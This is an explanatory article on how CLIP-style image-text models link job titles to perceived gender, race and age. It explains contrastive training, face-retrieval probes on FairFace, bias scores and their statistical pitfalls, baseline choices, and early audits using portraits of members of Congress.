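# Occupational stereotypes in CLIP and similar image-text models

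## What is a CLIP-style model, and what is a job stereotype in one?

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks that OpenAI released in January 2021. One network, the image encoder, turns a picture into a list of several hundred numbers. The other, the text encoder, turns a phrase into a list of the same length. Each list is called an embedding and can be pictured as an arrow in a space with several hundred dimensions. Training adjusts the networks so that the arrows for a picture and its caption point in more similar directions. A computer can then measure how well any picture fits any phrase. Other organisations have since trained their own models in the same way, and "CLIP-style model" refers to all of them.

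The comparison works for any phrase, including job titles. A researcher can embed "a photo of a doctor", compare it with a few thousand photographs of faces, and count how many of the nearest faces belong to each demographic group.

### How the training works

Two embeddings match well when the angle between them is small. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of that angle. It is 1 when the embeddings point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. CLIP scales every embedding to length one, so the cosine equals the dot product, which is found by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results.

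*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes how OpenAI gathered 400 million pictures with accompanying text from public sources on the internet. To cover many subjects, the team searched for text containing any of 500,000 queries and kept up to 20,000 pairs per query. The text is whatever came with each picture online. Nobody wrote labels for the purpose, and the team did not filter the text.

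Training goes batch by batch. From N pairs the encoders produce N image embeddings and N caption embeddings, and the computer fills an N by N table with the cosine similarity of every image to every caption. The N cells on the diagonal hold the true pairs, and the other N² − N cells hold wrong pairings. OpenAI used N = 32,768, which makes over a billion cells per step. A loss function condenses the table into one number, which is low when the diagonal stands out from the rest, and each training step adjusts both encoders slightly to lower it. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, write CLIP's loss out in full:

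$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_j}}+\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{t\,x_j\cdot y_i}}\right)$$

Here $x_i$ is the embedding of image $i$, $y_i$ is the embedding of its caption, and $t$ is a scaling factor learned along with the rest of the model. The first fraction runs along a row of the table and gives the share that goes to image $i$'s own caption, out of all the captions in the batch. The second runs down a column and gives the share that goes to caption $i$'s own image. The loss is symmetric because both directions count equally.

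Take a batch of three: a dog on a beach, a bridge at night, and a studio portrait with the caption "our new accountant". Suppose that half-trained encoders produce these cosine similarities:

| | dog caption | bridge caption | accountant caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog picture | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| bridge picture | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| portrait | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

With $t = 10$, the dog picture's own caption gets a share of $e^3/(e^3+e^1+e^0)$, or about 0.84. The portrait is equally similar to the dog caption and its own, so its own caption gets only 0.42. Averaging the negative logarithms of the matching pairs' shares over the three rows and three columns gives a loss of 0.49. If all the similarities were equal, the loss would be log 3, or about 1.10. If later training steps lower the portrait's similarity to the dog caption from 0.20 to 0.00 and leave the other cells unchanged,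 the loss falls to 0.38.

The formula does not specify which features of the portrait the model should use to match it to the text. The model could use a ledger on the desk. It could also use the sitter's sex, if training pictures with "accountant" in the caption show men more often than women.

### Classification and search

The trained encoders can sort pictures into categories that nobody trained them to recognise, which is called zero-shot classification. The user puts each category name into a prompt template, such as "A photo of a {label}.", and embeds the resulting phrases. Each picture then gets the label whose phrase has the embedding most similar to the picture's. On ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories, CLIP classified 76.2% of pictures correctly this way, matching ResNet-50, an older network trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training pictures.

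A zero-shot classifier can only assign labels from the list it receives, so its results can depend heavily on that list. Radford and colleagues gave CLIP photographs of faces along with labels for race and gender, crime-related labels such as "thief", and non-human labels such as "animal". CLIP put 35.0% of the children aged three to nine into a crime-related or non-human category. When the team added one more label, "child", the figure dropped to 4.3%. Likewise, a face that CLIP labels "nurse" when the only alternative is "surgeon" might get a different label from a longer list of jobs.

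Image search runs the comparison in the other direction. The user embeds one phrase, and the computer ranks a collection of pictures by their similarity to it and returns the top few, even if none is a good match in absolute terms. In CLIP and similar models, image embeddings and text embeddings stay some distance apart even after training, which *BiCLIP* (2026) calls the modality gap. An image and a phrase are therefore "near" each other only in comparison with other images or phrases.

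### The main families, and where they are in use

OpenAI published CLIP's weights but not its training data. That left a gap for OpenCLIP, an open-source project whose models train on LAION, a public collection of image-text pairs from the web. Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, trained OpenCLIP models on up to 2.3 billion English pairs. They used the same image-encoder designs as OpenAI and largely the same recipe, yet their models improved faster with scale at image search and more slowly at classification. They suspect the training data. For the study of stereotypes this pairing is handy, since it comes close to holding the design fixed while the data change, and anyone can look up what the LAION captions contain. (Names such as ViT-B/32 or ViT-L/14, which recur in this literature, give the type of image encoder,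 its size by letter, and the width in pixels of the patches into which it cuts a picture.)

Google's SigLIP models use a different loss from CLIP's. Zhai and colleagues treat each cell of the table as a separate yes-or-no question about whether the image and text match, so the three-pair batch above becomes nine questions, with three yeses and six noes. In *SigLIP 2*, Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) trained the later generation on 10 billion images with text in 109 languages, and they filtered the data to reduce skews in which groups appear and what they appear with. OpenAI did not do this for the original CLIP, so results from 2021 may not hold for SigLIP 2.

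In 2026 these image encoders often serve as components of other models, especially chat models that accept images. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (2026) describes attaching a ready-made encoder to a language model as the dominant approach, often using CLIP or SigLIP for images. This practice may be declining. In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) report that most multimodal models still use a pretrained encoder, commonly SigLIP 2, but that the Chinese model Kimi K3 uses one trained from scratch. In their experiments, pretraining the encoder separately gave no advantage for the same amount of compute. According to *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026), the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 has no image encoder, while a larger version still has one.

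### What counts as a job stereotype

A CLIP-style model has a job stereotype when a job phrase lies closer to one group's images than to another's, even though nothing in the images bears on anyone's job. This definition depends only on distances, so it applies whether or not the model believes anything. *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* (Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) similarly defines bias in general as a disproportionate association between a word and one demographic group compared with others.

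Researchers mostly test for job stereotypes with photographs of faces, which remove most of the legitimate evidence about a person's job. Everyday photographs of faces still contain collars, glasses, make-up and scraps of background. If the men in a collection wear ties more often than the women do, the model may place "executive" closer to the men's photographs because of the ties. Hamidieh and colleagues therefore go a little too far when they argue that such a picture contains only a face, so the model's own bias must be the whole explanation for any link to a word. But it is hard to see what would remove more of the evidence without making the picture artificial.

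A sound inference from a uniform or a tool can look like a stereotype. A photograph of someone in scrubs with a stethoscope should lie near "doctor", whoever the person is. It would suggest a stereotype if the same scrubs lay nearer to "doctor" on a man and nearer to "nurse" on a woman. Testing for that requires pictures that show the job.

The other is error in classifying gender. In *Benchmarking CLIP for Zero-Shot Face and Periocular Gender Estimation*, Alonso-Fernandez, Hernandez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) had CLIP label 11,299 photographs as male or female. On full faces, the best version was right 95.54% of the time. On crops of the eyes alone, the same version correctly labelled 98.8% of the men but only 54.86% of the women. Most of that gap came from a misplaced cut-off between the two labels, and moving it raised accuracy for women to 87.64%. The test involved no job titles, so these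 errors are not job stereotypes.

A model can also classify gender perfectly and still associate some jobs more with one gender. Radford and colleagues ran CLIP on official portraits of members of the US Congress, and it classified every member's gender correctly. But it attached "doctor" and "executive" more often to the men and "judge" more often to the women, although they all held the same office.

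### Perceived gender and perceived race

Counting men and women among the nearest faces requires a label on every face. In nearly all this research, the labels record how a person looks to an annotator, so the accurate terms are "perceived gender" and "perceived race". FairFace, the most common source of faces, has 108,501 photographs, mostly from the photo site Flickr. Annotators sorted them, without asking the people pictured, into two genders and seven groups: White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino. Radford and colleagues used these categories for comparability, but called them reductive and noted that they leave out large groups of people.

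In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) had two people label the same 648 images. Their agreement on race was 0.654 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That figure is probably too high, because the team used a classifier's labels to help pick the images. The two annotators often disagreed over which faces were White, Latino or Middle Eastern, and over which were East Asian or Southeast Asian. The team acknowledges that the labeling scheme also mixes race with ethnicity.

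Gender labels were more reliable. The team's automatic classifier never confused male with female on these images, though it sometimes assigned a gender from clothing when most of the person was not visible. Neither result applies to people who don't fit a male/female split.

Random errors in race labels mix the groups together and shrink any measured gap between them, so they are more likely to hide a real link between perceived race and jobs than to create a false one. Errors that follow clothing or hairstyle are more likely to create a false link, because the model may respond to the same cues as the annotator. Either way, a finding about perceived race deserves more caution than an equally large one about perceived gender.

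### Two kinds of harm, and the claim in question

Hamidieh and colleagues distinguish representational harm, in which a system misportrays people and so feeds a stereotype, from allocative harm, in which assumptions about people lead to an unfair distribution of resources or opportunities. A picture search for "nurse" that returns only women causes representational harm, even if no one bases a decision on it. A recruitment tool that ranked applicants' photographs by their similarity to "surgeon" would cause allocative harm. Skewed embeddings are direct evidence of a risk of misportrayal but much weaker evidence about hiring, where the outcome also depends on whether anyone builds such a tool and what other inputs it uses.

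Siddiqui, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Surgeons Are Indian Males and Speech Therapists Are White Females*, raise the danger for recruitment but did not test any recruitment system. They also summarise the common view that CLIP-style models align high-status roles such as doctor and CEO with white men, and roles such as nurse and caregiver with women or marginalised groups. Their title does not fit this view well, because it pairs surgeons with Indian men. The view combines three links, between prestigious jobs and men, between prestigious jobs and white people, and between care jobs and women. Any one could hold without the others.

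They cite a weak source for this claim. *Vision-Language Models display a strong gender bias* (Konavoor, Dandekar and colleagues, 2025) compared job and activity phrases with 220 photographs of faces, half perceived as male and half as female. The most skewed phrases fit familiar stereotypes, with "CEO" and "engineer" on the male side and "nurse" and "caregiver" on the female side. But the category averages put domestic labour on the male side and technical labour on the female side, and five of the six averages fall outside their own confidence intervals. The study did not test race, so it does not support the part of the claim about white people.

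## How is the link between a job and a group measured?

Most tests for job stereotypes in CLIP-style models run an image search over a large set of face photographs and count who appears in the top results. This is easy to do, but turning the count into a meaningful measure is harder, and some published comparisons get that step wrong.

### The standard probe

The recipe has six steps:

1. Write a list of jobs.
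2. Put each job into a prompt template, such as "a photo of a {job}", and embed the phrase with the text encoder.
3. Embed every photograph in a face gallery, usually FairFace, with the image encoder.
4. Compute the cosine similarity between the phrase and each photograph.
5. Keep the *k* photographs with the highest similarity, usually 100.
6. Count the perceived genders and races among them.

If $n_i$ of the $k$ faces are labeled as group $i$, that group's share is $p_i = n_i/k$. Every top-k score below uses these shares.

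Step 5 always yields 100 faces, even when the phrase fits none of them. The occupation list that Hamidieh and colleagues use contains "printer" and "drawer", and a model trained on web captions has probably seen those words more often with office machines and furniture than with people. To detect such cases, they propose comparing a phrase's average similarity to its top faces with the same figure for each of the 10,000 most common English words. A phrase at 75% has a higher average than three quarters of those words. When the percentage is low, the ranking of faces means little, even if most of the top faces belong to one group.

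The result depends as much on the gallery of images as on the phrase. Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) built *FairFace* to fix the shortage of non-white faces in earlier collections. They first labelled 7,125 faces from random Flickr photographs to estimate the racial make-up of each country's pictures. They then sampled countries unevenly so that white faces would not dominate, and stopped sampling from the United States and Europe once they had enough white faces from there. Three crowd workers labelled each face, and the team kept a label if at least two agreed. If all three differed, three more workers labelled the face, and the team discarded it if they also disagreed.

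Both choices affect what the probe can show. Discarding disputed faces leaves out some of the people whose group is hardest to tell, so the groups look more distinct than they are in life. And because the sampling went by country, the race labels probably go along with differences in clothing, background and camera. A job phrase might respond to any of those. (The faces are real photographs, although Berg, Hall and colleagues (2022), in *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away*, describe them as computer-generated.)

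### Two studies that use it

Hamidieh and colleagues built a list of 374 words called So-B-IT, about 165 of them occupations. They started from word lists in earlier research, asked GPT-3.5 for more, and kept about 40% of its suggestions. They chose words they thought could lead to harmful associations, so an average over the list does not describe jobs in general. They put nouns into the template "a photo of a/an [noun]" and searched FairFace's training set.

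They tested four models:

- OpenAI's CLIP, with the ViT-B/32 image encoder
- an OpenCLIP model with the much larger ViT-H/14, trained on two billion LAION pairs
- FaceCLIP, trained on the LAION pictures that show faces
- DebiasCLIP, a version of CLIP that Berg and colleagues had altered to weaken its gender associations

The first two models differ in both size and training data, so either difference could explain a gap between them.

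Some of the occupation words, such as "actress", "waitress", "policeman" and "delivery man", already specify a gender. In OpenCLIP, "delivery man" is the occupation word most strongly associated with men, and "princess" is the one most strongly associated with women. A model has to associate these words with one gender to represent their meaning correctly. There are too few such titles to change an average over 165 words much, but they do distort any list of the most skewed jobs.

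Siddiqui and colleagues avoided that problem, except with "midwife", by using only 33 healthcare roles. Of these, 14 were kinds of physician, 13 were nursing, technical or emergency roles, and six were hospital administration roles, such as receptionist and guard. Their template was "Photo of a {professional}". They ran two OpenAI models (ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32) and two OpenCLIP models (ViT-L/14 and ViT-H/14), again with the top 100 faces. They also counted faces in three age bands: young (0–19), adult (20–49) and old (50 and over). They published the average shares for every role, so anyone can compute other scores.

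### From shares to scores

In their results for "nurse", 4.25% of the retrieved faces were male on average across the four models, or 17 of 400. The share is the easiest result to read, but researchers studying dozens of jobs and several groups usually want one number per job.

Hamidieh and colleagues use **normalised entropy**, which measures how evenly the faces spread over $C$ groups:

$$\tilde H=-\frac{1}{\ln C}\sum_{i=1}^{C}p_i\ln p_i$$

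The measure is 1 when all groups have equal shares and 0 when one group takes every place. Lower values therefore mean more skew, which is easy to misread in a chart. For "nurse", the value is about 0.25.

Siddiqui and colleagues use the **Jensen–Shannon divergence**, which compares the observed shares $p$ with baseline shares $b$ by way of the midpoint between them, $m_i=\tfrac12(p_i+b_i)$:

$$\mathrm{JS}=\frac12\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{m_i}+\frac12\sum_i b_i\ln\frac{b_i}{m_i}$$

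The divergence is 0 when the shares match the baseline. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. For "nurse", with a 50/50 baseline, the midpoint is 27.1% male and 72.9% female. The first sum is 0.183 and the second is 0.117, so the divergence, which is their average, is 0.150 nats.

Berg and colleagues took two measures from research on search rankings. **Skew** compares a group's share with its desired share $d_i$, and **MaxSkew** keeps the largest value:

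$$\mathrm{Skew}_i=\ln\frac{p_i}{d_i},\qquad \mathrm{MaxSkew}=\max_i\,\mathrm{Skew}_i$$

For "nurse", the skew is ln(0.9575/0.5) = 0.65 for women and ln(0.0425/0.5) = −2.47 for men. MaxSkew is the larger value, 0.65, so it barely reflects how underrepresented men are. If the men's share fell from 4.25% to 1%, MaxSkew would rise only to 0.68.

All these scores ignore order within the top 100. The **normalised discounted cumulative KL-divergence**, or NDKL, takes it into account. It looks at the first face, then the first two, then the first three, and so on down the ranking. At each stage it measures how far the shares so far, $D_i$, depart from the desired shares $D$, and it gives early stages more weight:

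$$\mathrm{NDKL}=\frac1Z\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\mathrm{KL}(D_i\,\|\,D)}{\log_2(i+1)},\qquad Z=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_j D_i(j)\ln\big(D_i(j)/D(j)\big)$. Suppose a search returns four faces in the order woman, woman, man, man. Women and men have equal shares overall, so MaxSkew is 0, but NDKL is 0.45 because the first two faces are both women. In the order woman, man, woman, man, NDKL is 0.28. Neither order can give an NDKL of zero, because the first face alone always belongs to a single group. Computing NDKL for "nurse" requires the full ranking, which the published shares don't contain.

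Of these scores, only the plain share and the skew of a single group show which group a job is linked to. Entropy, divergence and MaxSkew are the same for a job with 4% men as for a job with 96% men. A high average over many jobs therefore shows that the model sorts jobs by gender, but not whether it sorts them the expected way.

The result also depends on whether entropy is computed before or after averaging across models. For "dermatologist", the male share was 78%, 81%, 24% and 13% in the four models that Siddiqui and colleagues tested. The average is 49%, which gives a normalised entropy of almost exactly 1, as if no model were skewed. Computing each model's entropy before averaging gives 0.70.

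### Scores for gender, age and race are not on one scale

Siddiqui and colleagues note that the Jensen–Shannon divergence cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.693. That is true of any two distributions, but against equal shares the limit is much lower. If all the faces belong to one of $C$ groups, the formula reduces to

$$\mathrm{JS}_{\max}=\frac12\left[\ln\frac{2C}{C+1}+\ln 2-\frac{\ln(C+1)}{C}\right]$$

The limit therefore rises with the number of groups. So does MaxSkew's, which is ln $C$.

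| | Gender (2 groups) | Age (3 groups) | Race (7 groups) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest possible divergence | 0.216 | 0.318 | 0.478 |
| Highest possible MaxSkew | 0.693 | 1.099 | 1.946 |
| Divergence for "nurse" | 0.150 | 0.146 | 0.028 |
| Divergence as a share of the highest possible | 70% | 46% | 6% |

"Nurse" is far more skewed by gender than by age when each divergence score is divided by its maximum possible value, although the raw scores are about the same. There are other ways to put the scores on one scale, but there is little reason to compare the raw scores.

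Berg and colleagues make such a raw comparison for the unaltered CLIP model, using adjectives such as "smart" and "criminal" in place of jobs. They report a MaxSkew of 0.549 for race and 0.233 for gender, and conclude that the racial bias is more than twice the gender bias. If the desired shares are equal, the race figure is 28% of its maximum and the gender figure is 34%, so the gender bias is larger when each is measured against its maximum.

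Siddiqui and colleagues likewise name age as the strongest of the three biases because its bars are the tallest. The different ceilings explain part of age's lead over gender, but not its lead over race, which has the highest ceiling. The make-up of the gallery, discussed below, is a better explanation.

### Averages over the whole gallery

The top 100 is about one in 870 of the faces in FairFace's training set, and the rest have no effect on the result. Other scores use every face, comparing a phrase's average similarity to one group's photographs with its average similarity to another group's.

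The simplest version is the mean difference that Konavoor and colleagues use. For a phrase with embedding $t$, and with $v$ for the embeddings of the $N_m$ male and $N_f$ female photographs, it is

$$\mathrm{Bias}=\frac{1}{N_m}\sum_{i=1}^{N_m} t\cdot v_i^{m}-\frac{1}{N_f}\sum_{j=1}^{N_f} t\cdot v_j^{f}$$

A positive score means the job is more strongly associated with men than with women, and a negative score means the reverse. Because each group is averaged separately, having twice as many men as women in the gallery does not by itself shift the score.

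The raw difference is hard to interpret, because similarities of faces to a phrase may all lie within a narrow band. Hamidieh and colleagues therefore divide by the spread. Their score, C-ASC, compares group $G$ with everyone else, $\bar G$:

$$\text{C-ASC}(c,G)=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x\in G}s(c,x)-\operatorname{mean}_{x\in\bar G}s(c,x)}{\operatorname{std}_{x\in G\cup\bar G}\,s(c,x)}$$

Here $s(c,x)$ is the cosine similarity between phrase $c$ and photograph $x$. The score is an effect size. A score of 0.5 means that the average face in the group is half a standard deviation more similar to the phrase than the average face outside the group.

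A modest difference in average similarity can produce a very lopsided top 100. Suppose a gallery the size of FairFace has equal numbers of women and men, and the similarities in each group follow bell curves of equal width. If the women's average is 0.2 standard deviations higher, about 66 of the top 100 faces are women. The number rises to about 85 at 0.5 standard deviations and about 97 at 1 standard deviation. So a paper that reports "97 of the top 100" and one that reports an effect size of about 1 may be describing the same model.

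The two kinds of score can also contradict each other. If both groups have the same average but the women's scores are spread 20% more widely, about 88 of the top 100 are women, even though the mean difference is zero. Similarly, a few dozen photographs of women in hospital scrubs could fill much of the top 100 for "nurse" but hardly change an average over some 40,000 women. The top 100 is the right measure of what an image search will display, while the average is better evidence of how the model places a whole group.

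Effect sizes in this field derive from the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which has been unreliable with CLIP. WEAT compares two sets of concepts, such as words for "career" and words for "family", to measure whether one set is closer to images of men and the other to images of women. It divides the result by the spread across the concepts. Berg and colleagues found that WEAT gave opposite signs on two collections of face images, FairFace and UTKFace, and that small changes to the template also flipped the sign. They used MaxSkew and NDKL instead because these were more reliable. C-ASC takes one phrase at a time and divides by the spread across tens of thousands of images, which should make it more stable than WEAT, which uses the spread across a handful of words. This is only an expectation, so a study that relies on C-ASC should still check it with several wordings.

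The probe can also run in reverse, from photographs to job titles. In *Biased Attention*, Mandal, Leavy and Little (2023) gave CLIP a list of 100 job titles and had it pick the best one for photographs of men and of women, drawn in sets of ten each. With the ViT-B/32 encoder, the three most frequent titles covered 63% of the predictions for women and 45% of those for men. The reverse probe measures something different because the model picks only one title per photograph from the whole list. A search for "nurse" may therefore return only women although the model's usual title for a woman is "beautician". The percentages are rough because they come from so few photographs.

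### How much is chance?

A model always returns the same 100 faces for the same phrase and gallery, but the gallery is only a sample, so the number of men among those faces depends partly on which photographs it happens to include. If a job had no link to gender and the gallery were evenly split between men and women, the count of men would vary around 50 with a standard deviation of 5, and would fall between 40 and 60 about 96% of the time.

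The smaller skews could be due to chance. Siddiqui and colleagues call a role strongly gendered when one gender's share reaches 60%. A job with no link to gender would reach that threshold by chance about 6% of the time, so about two of the 33 roles would qualify in each model even if it had no bias. The skew for "nurse" is too large for this doubt to apply, since the male share was between 1% and 10% in every model.

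Race counts are noisier relative to their size. With seven equal groups, each would get about 14 of the 100 places on average, but could easily get anywhere from 7 to 21. Every job therefore has a "top race" even with no bias, and that group would have 19 or 20 faces on average. Chance also inflates the summary scores. For an unlinked phrase, the expected divergence is roughly $(C-1)/8k$, which is six times as high for seven groups as for two.

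These figures assume that the 100 places are independent, which they probably aren't. If a phrase mostly matches one style of photograph, such as studio portraits against a plain wall, the top 100 may come from a few small clusters, which would make the real uncertainty larger. A larger *k*, such as the 1,000 that Berg and colleagues use, reduces the noise but includes faces that match the phrase less well.

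Konavoor and colleagues describe two better ways to handle chance, and their procedure is more trustworthy than their published category averages. One is the bootstrap, in which a computer draws a new set of photographs from each gender's gallery, with repeats allowed, and recomputes the score. It does this 1,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results forms a confidence interval. If the interval includes zero, the data are compatible with no link.

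The other is a label-swap test, which pools all the faces, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and recomputes the scores. Since the split has nothing to do with gender, these scores reflect only chance. Konavoor and colleagues report that the real scores were 1.84 to 2.00 times as large as the average for random splits, and they treat any ratio above 1 as bias beyond chance. That rule is too lenient, since many random splits will exceed their own average. The usual practice is to calculate the fraction of random splits with scores at least as large as the real one.

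Researchers can't use either method to tell whether the probe measures what it should. For that check they need control words with known answers, which few job studies include. *Interactive Discovery and Exploration of Visual Bias in Generative Text-to-Image Models* (2025) reports such a check with 50 hand-picked FairFace photographs per group. "Beard" was much more similar to the men's photographs than to the women's, as expected, and "person" showed no significant difference between Latino and white faces. The second result is weaker evidence because 50 photographs per group are too few to detect a small difference.

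### How much is wording?

Both of the large top-100 studies used a single template for job titles, so their results cannot show whether another wording would have returned different faces. Bootstrapping over the photographs would not help, because the phrase stays the same in every round.

Evidence from text-only models suggests a serious risk that the choice of template will change the result. *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings* (2025) tested BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, for gender differences in character traits. The score for "empathy" was 2.49 with one family of templates, which would count as clear bias, and 0.07 with another, which would count as none. CLIP's text encoder is a different kind of model trained on a different task, so the effect may differ in size.

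For CLIP itself, the clearest warning that prompt wording can affect results comes from a repeat of OpenAI's audit with crime-related labels. OpenAI found that CLIP put 24.4% of Indian faces, 16.4% of Black faces and 24.9% of white faces under one of those labels. Berg and colleagues repeated the test with the template "a photo of a {}" and got 2.7%, 3.0% and 26.9%. Wording may not explain the whole gap, because OpenAI did not give enough detail to show whether it used a template, and the two teams may have used different versions of CLIP. Still, the two tests lead to different conclusions about Indian faces, which received these labels about as often as white faces in OpenAI's audit but about a tenth as often in the repeat.

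The standard remedy is to use several templates. Konavoor and colleagues average the embeddings of phrases such as "A person performing {x}" and "An occupation that involves {x}" before comparing them with any face. Berg and colleagues compute a score for each template and then average the scores. Keeping the scores separate lets a reader see how much they differ.

### A gallery with few older people

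In *Exploring Vision Language Models for Facial Attribute Recognition*, AlDahoul, Tan and colleagues (2024) count 86,744 photographs in FairFace's training set and 10,954 in its test set, about 11,000 fewer in total than the usual figure of 108,501. The training set is less balanced than FairFace's reputation suggests. In it, 53% of the faces are labelled "male". White faces make up 19.1%, Middle Eastern faces 10.6%, and the other five groups between 12% and 16% each.

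Hamidieh and colleagues treat the groups as equal in size and don't correct for differences. This hardly matters for gender but matters more for race, because a search that picked faces at random would return about 19 white and 11 Middle Eastern faces in every 100. That imbalance alone gives a MaxSkew of 0.29 against a baseline of one seventh for each group. Normalised entropy is less sensitive to the imbalance, and the whole training set scores 0.99 out of a maximum of 1.

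Age is where the balance fails. These are the shares in the training set:

| Age band | Photographs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | 12,200 | 14.1% |
| 10–19 | 9,103 | 10.5% |
| 20–39 | 44,848 | 51.7% |
| 40–59 | 16,972 | 19.6% |
| 60 and over | 3,621 | 4.2% |

Siddiqui and colleagues compare their three age bands with a baseline of one third each. But adults aged 20 to 49 make up somewhere between 52% and 71% of this gallery, so even a phrase with no link to age would return mostly adults and produce a divergence of 0.02 to 0.10 nats. The 59% adults returned for "speech therapist" may therefore not be a skew at all. The team suggests that the training data may contain too few young and old people. That may be true, but their result would look much the same if the models had no preference for adults. The "young" band also consists entirely of children and teenagers, so their absence from the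 results for a job like cardiologist is not evidence of a stereotype.

The imbalance can also distort the results for gender and race. In *Assessing Intersectional Bias in Representations of Pre-Trained Image Recognition Models*, Krug and Stober (2025) divided the training set by combinations of race, age and gender and found groups ranging from 22 photographs (Middle Eastern women over 70) to 2,972 (white women in their twenties). Only 842 photographs show people over 70, while 25,598 show people in their twenties. If a model links "judge" only to grey hair, and most of the older faces in the gallery are men, "judge" will return mostly men, and the probe will record an age stereotype as a gender stereotype.

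Krug and Stober reduced the problem by taking at most 640 photographs from each group. This evens out the large groups, but groups with fewer than 640 photographs remain smaller. Another option is to compare men and women within one age band at a time, which works well for people in their twenties but badly for people over 70.

### Equal shares or the real workforce?

Every top-k score except the plain share needs a baseline, and the choice of baseline can determine the conclusion. Both large job studies use equal shares as the baseline. Normalised entropy has this baseline built into its formula, since it reaches its maximum when the shares are equal.

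One argument for equal shares is that a woman's face is no good reason to rank her photograph lower for "surgeon" than a man's. Another is that a search that copied the makeup of today's workforce would help to preserve it. Berg and colleagues point out that applicants may be discouraged if every face an image search returns for a job belongs to another group, and that recruiters may be influenced too.

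The argument for using the real workforce as the baseline is that equal shares cannot show whether a model reproduces an existing imbalance or exaggerates it. Suppose that 85% of a country's nurses are women. The 95.75% in the example above is then about eleven points too high, and against this baseline MaxSkew falls from 0.65 to 0.12 and the divergence from 0.150 to 0.018. The direction of the skew can also change. If 90% of the people in a trade are men and the search returns 70% men, the result skews male relative to equal shares but female relative to the workforce. Workforce figures can also help explain a skew, even if they are not accepted as a target. *Debiasing CLIP* (2025) compares CLIP's gender bias in recognising jobs with the share of men in each job, and finds more bias in male-dominated occupations.

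Berg and colleagues don't think the dispute has a technical solution. They call the choice of desired shares normative, subjective and dependent on context. They accept that some links are legitimate, such as the one between men and "19th century dockworker". They restrict their own test to phrases like "a good person", which they think should be independent of any group. Job titles fall between these cases, which is why they are more disputed than "good" and "bad".

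The workforce baseline has practical problems too. CLIP's training pictures come from the web at large, so it is unclear which country's nurses should count, or in which year. National statistics also seldom use FairFace's seven racial groups. More seriously, a group's share of the top 100 results is not an estimate of its share of the workforce, because ranking can turn a small difference in scores into a large difference in share. If similarity to "nurse" depended only on perceived gender and women scored slightly higher, all 100 faces would be women, whether the real share was 55% or 95%. A search can therefore exceed the workforce figure even when the model does not overestimate it.

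A better starting point is the gallery's own make-up, which is what a search would return if the phrase made no difference. If the results differ from it by more than chance, that is direct evidence that the phrase favours some faces over others. Equal shares are then useful for judging whether a search page looks balanced, and workforce shares for judging whether it exaggerates the imbalance in the job itself. FairFace has nearly equal numbers of men and women, so the gallery and equal-share baselines are almost the same for gender. They are far apart for age, and for race they differ enough to matter when the skew is small. Readers can apply whichever baseline fits their question if a study publishes its raw shares, as Siddiqui and colleagues do, but not if it publishes only an entropy score.

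## Are prestige jobs tied to men and care jobs to women?

CLIP-style models link nursing and similar jobs to women in almost every published test, usually by a wide margin. They also link many prestigious jobs to men, but less strongly, and the results vary by model. Prestige may not explain the link to men, because the same models link security guards and ambulance drivers to men more strongly than they do surgeons.

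### Portraits from Congress

The first test of CLIP copied a method from sociology. For *Diagnosing Gender Bias in Image Recognition Systems*, Schwemmer, Knight and colleagues (2020) sent the official portraits of members of the US Congress to Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that gives each picture a few labels. Everyone in these portraits has the same job, wears business clothes and looks at the camera, so a neutral service should label men and women similarly. But women's portraits got about three times as many labels for body and looks (5.3 against 1.8), and men's got about one and a half times as many for occupation (4.7 against 3). The only occupation that came up more often for women was "television presenter".

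*Evaluating CLIP* (Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues at OpenAI, 2021) repeated the test with CLIP's ViT-L/14 encoder. For each portrait, the team kept every label to which CLIP gave a probability above a cut-off. The labels came from two lists, used separately. One had 300 occupations, and the other combined the labels that Google's, Amazon's and Microsoft's services had returned for the portraits, so it mixed jobs with words such as "blonde" and "tie".

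The team tried cut-offs of 0.5% and 4%. The probabilities for each portrait add up to 100% across the whole list, so if CLIP scored 300 occupations equally, each would get 0.33%. A cut-off of 0.5% therefore includes labels that score only slightly above average, while at most 25 labels can reach 4% for any one portrait.

At the 4% threshold, the top labels were sensible for both genders, such as "lawmaker", "legislator" and "congressman". At 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" began to appear for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men. The women's labels fit the stereotype about care and domestic work, while the men's labels are gendered but not prestigious. OpenAI did not publish how often any of these four labels appeared, so the size of the effect is unknown.

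With the pooled list, "executive" and "doctor" went more often to men. Only four occupations went more often to women: "newscaster", "television presenter", "newsreader" and "judge". A judge has at least as much standing as an executive, so even this early test did not show a simple link between prestige and men.

The choice of labels and cut-off also affected the result. "Television presenter" was on the list because a commercial service had already returned it for these portraits, so CLIP's possible labels came from systems with known gender biases. "Executive" never appeared for women at the 4% cut-off, but at 0.5% it appeared for both genders, and the labels most typical of men became words like "suit" and "tie". So CLIP did assign "executive" to congresswomen, but with a lower probability.

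### Searches over thousands of faces

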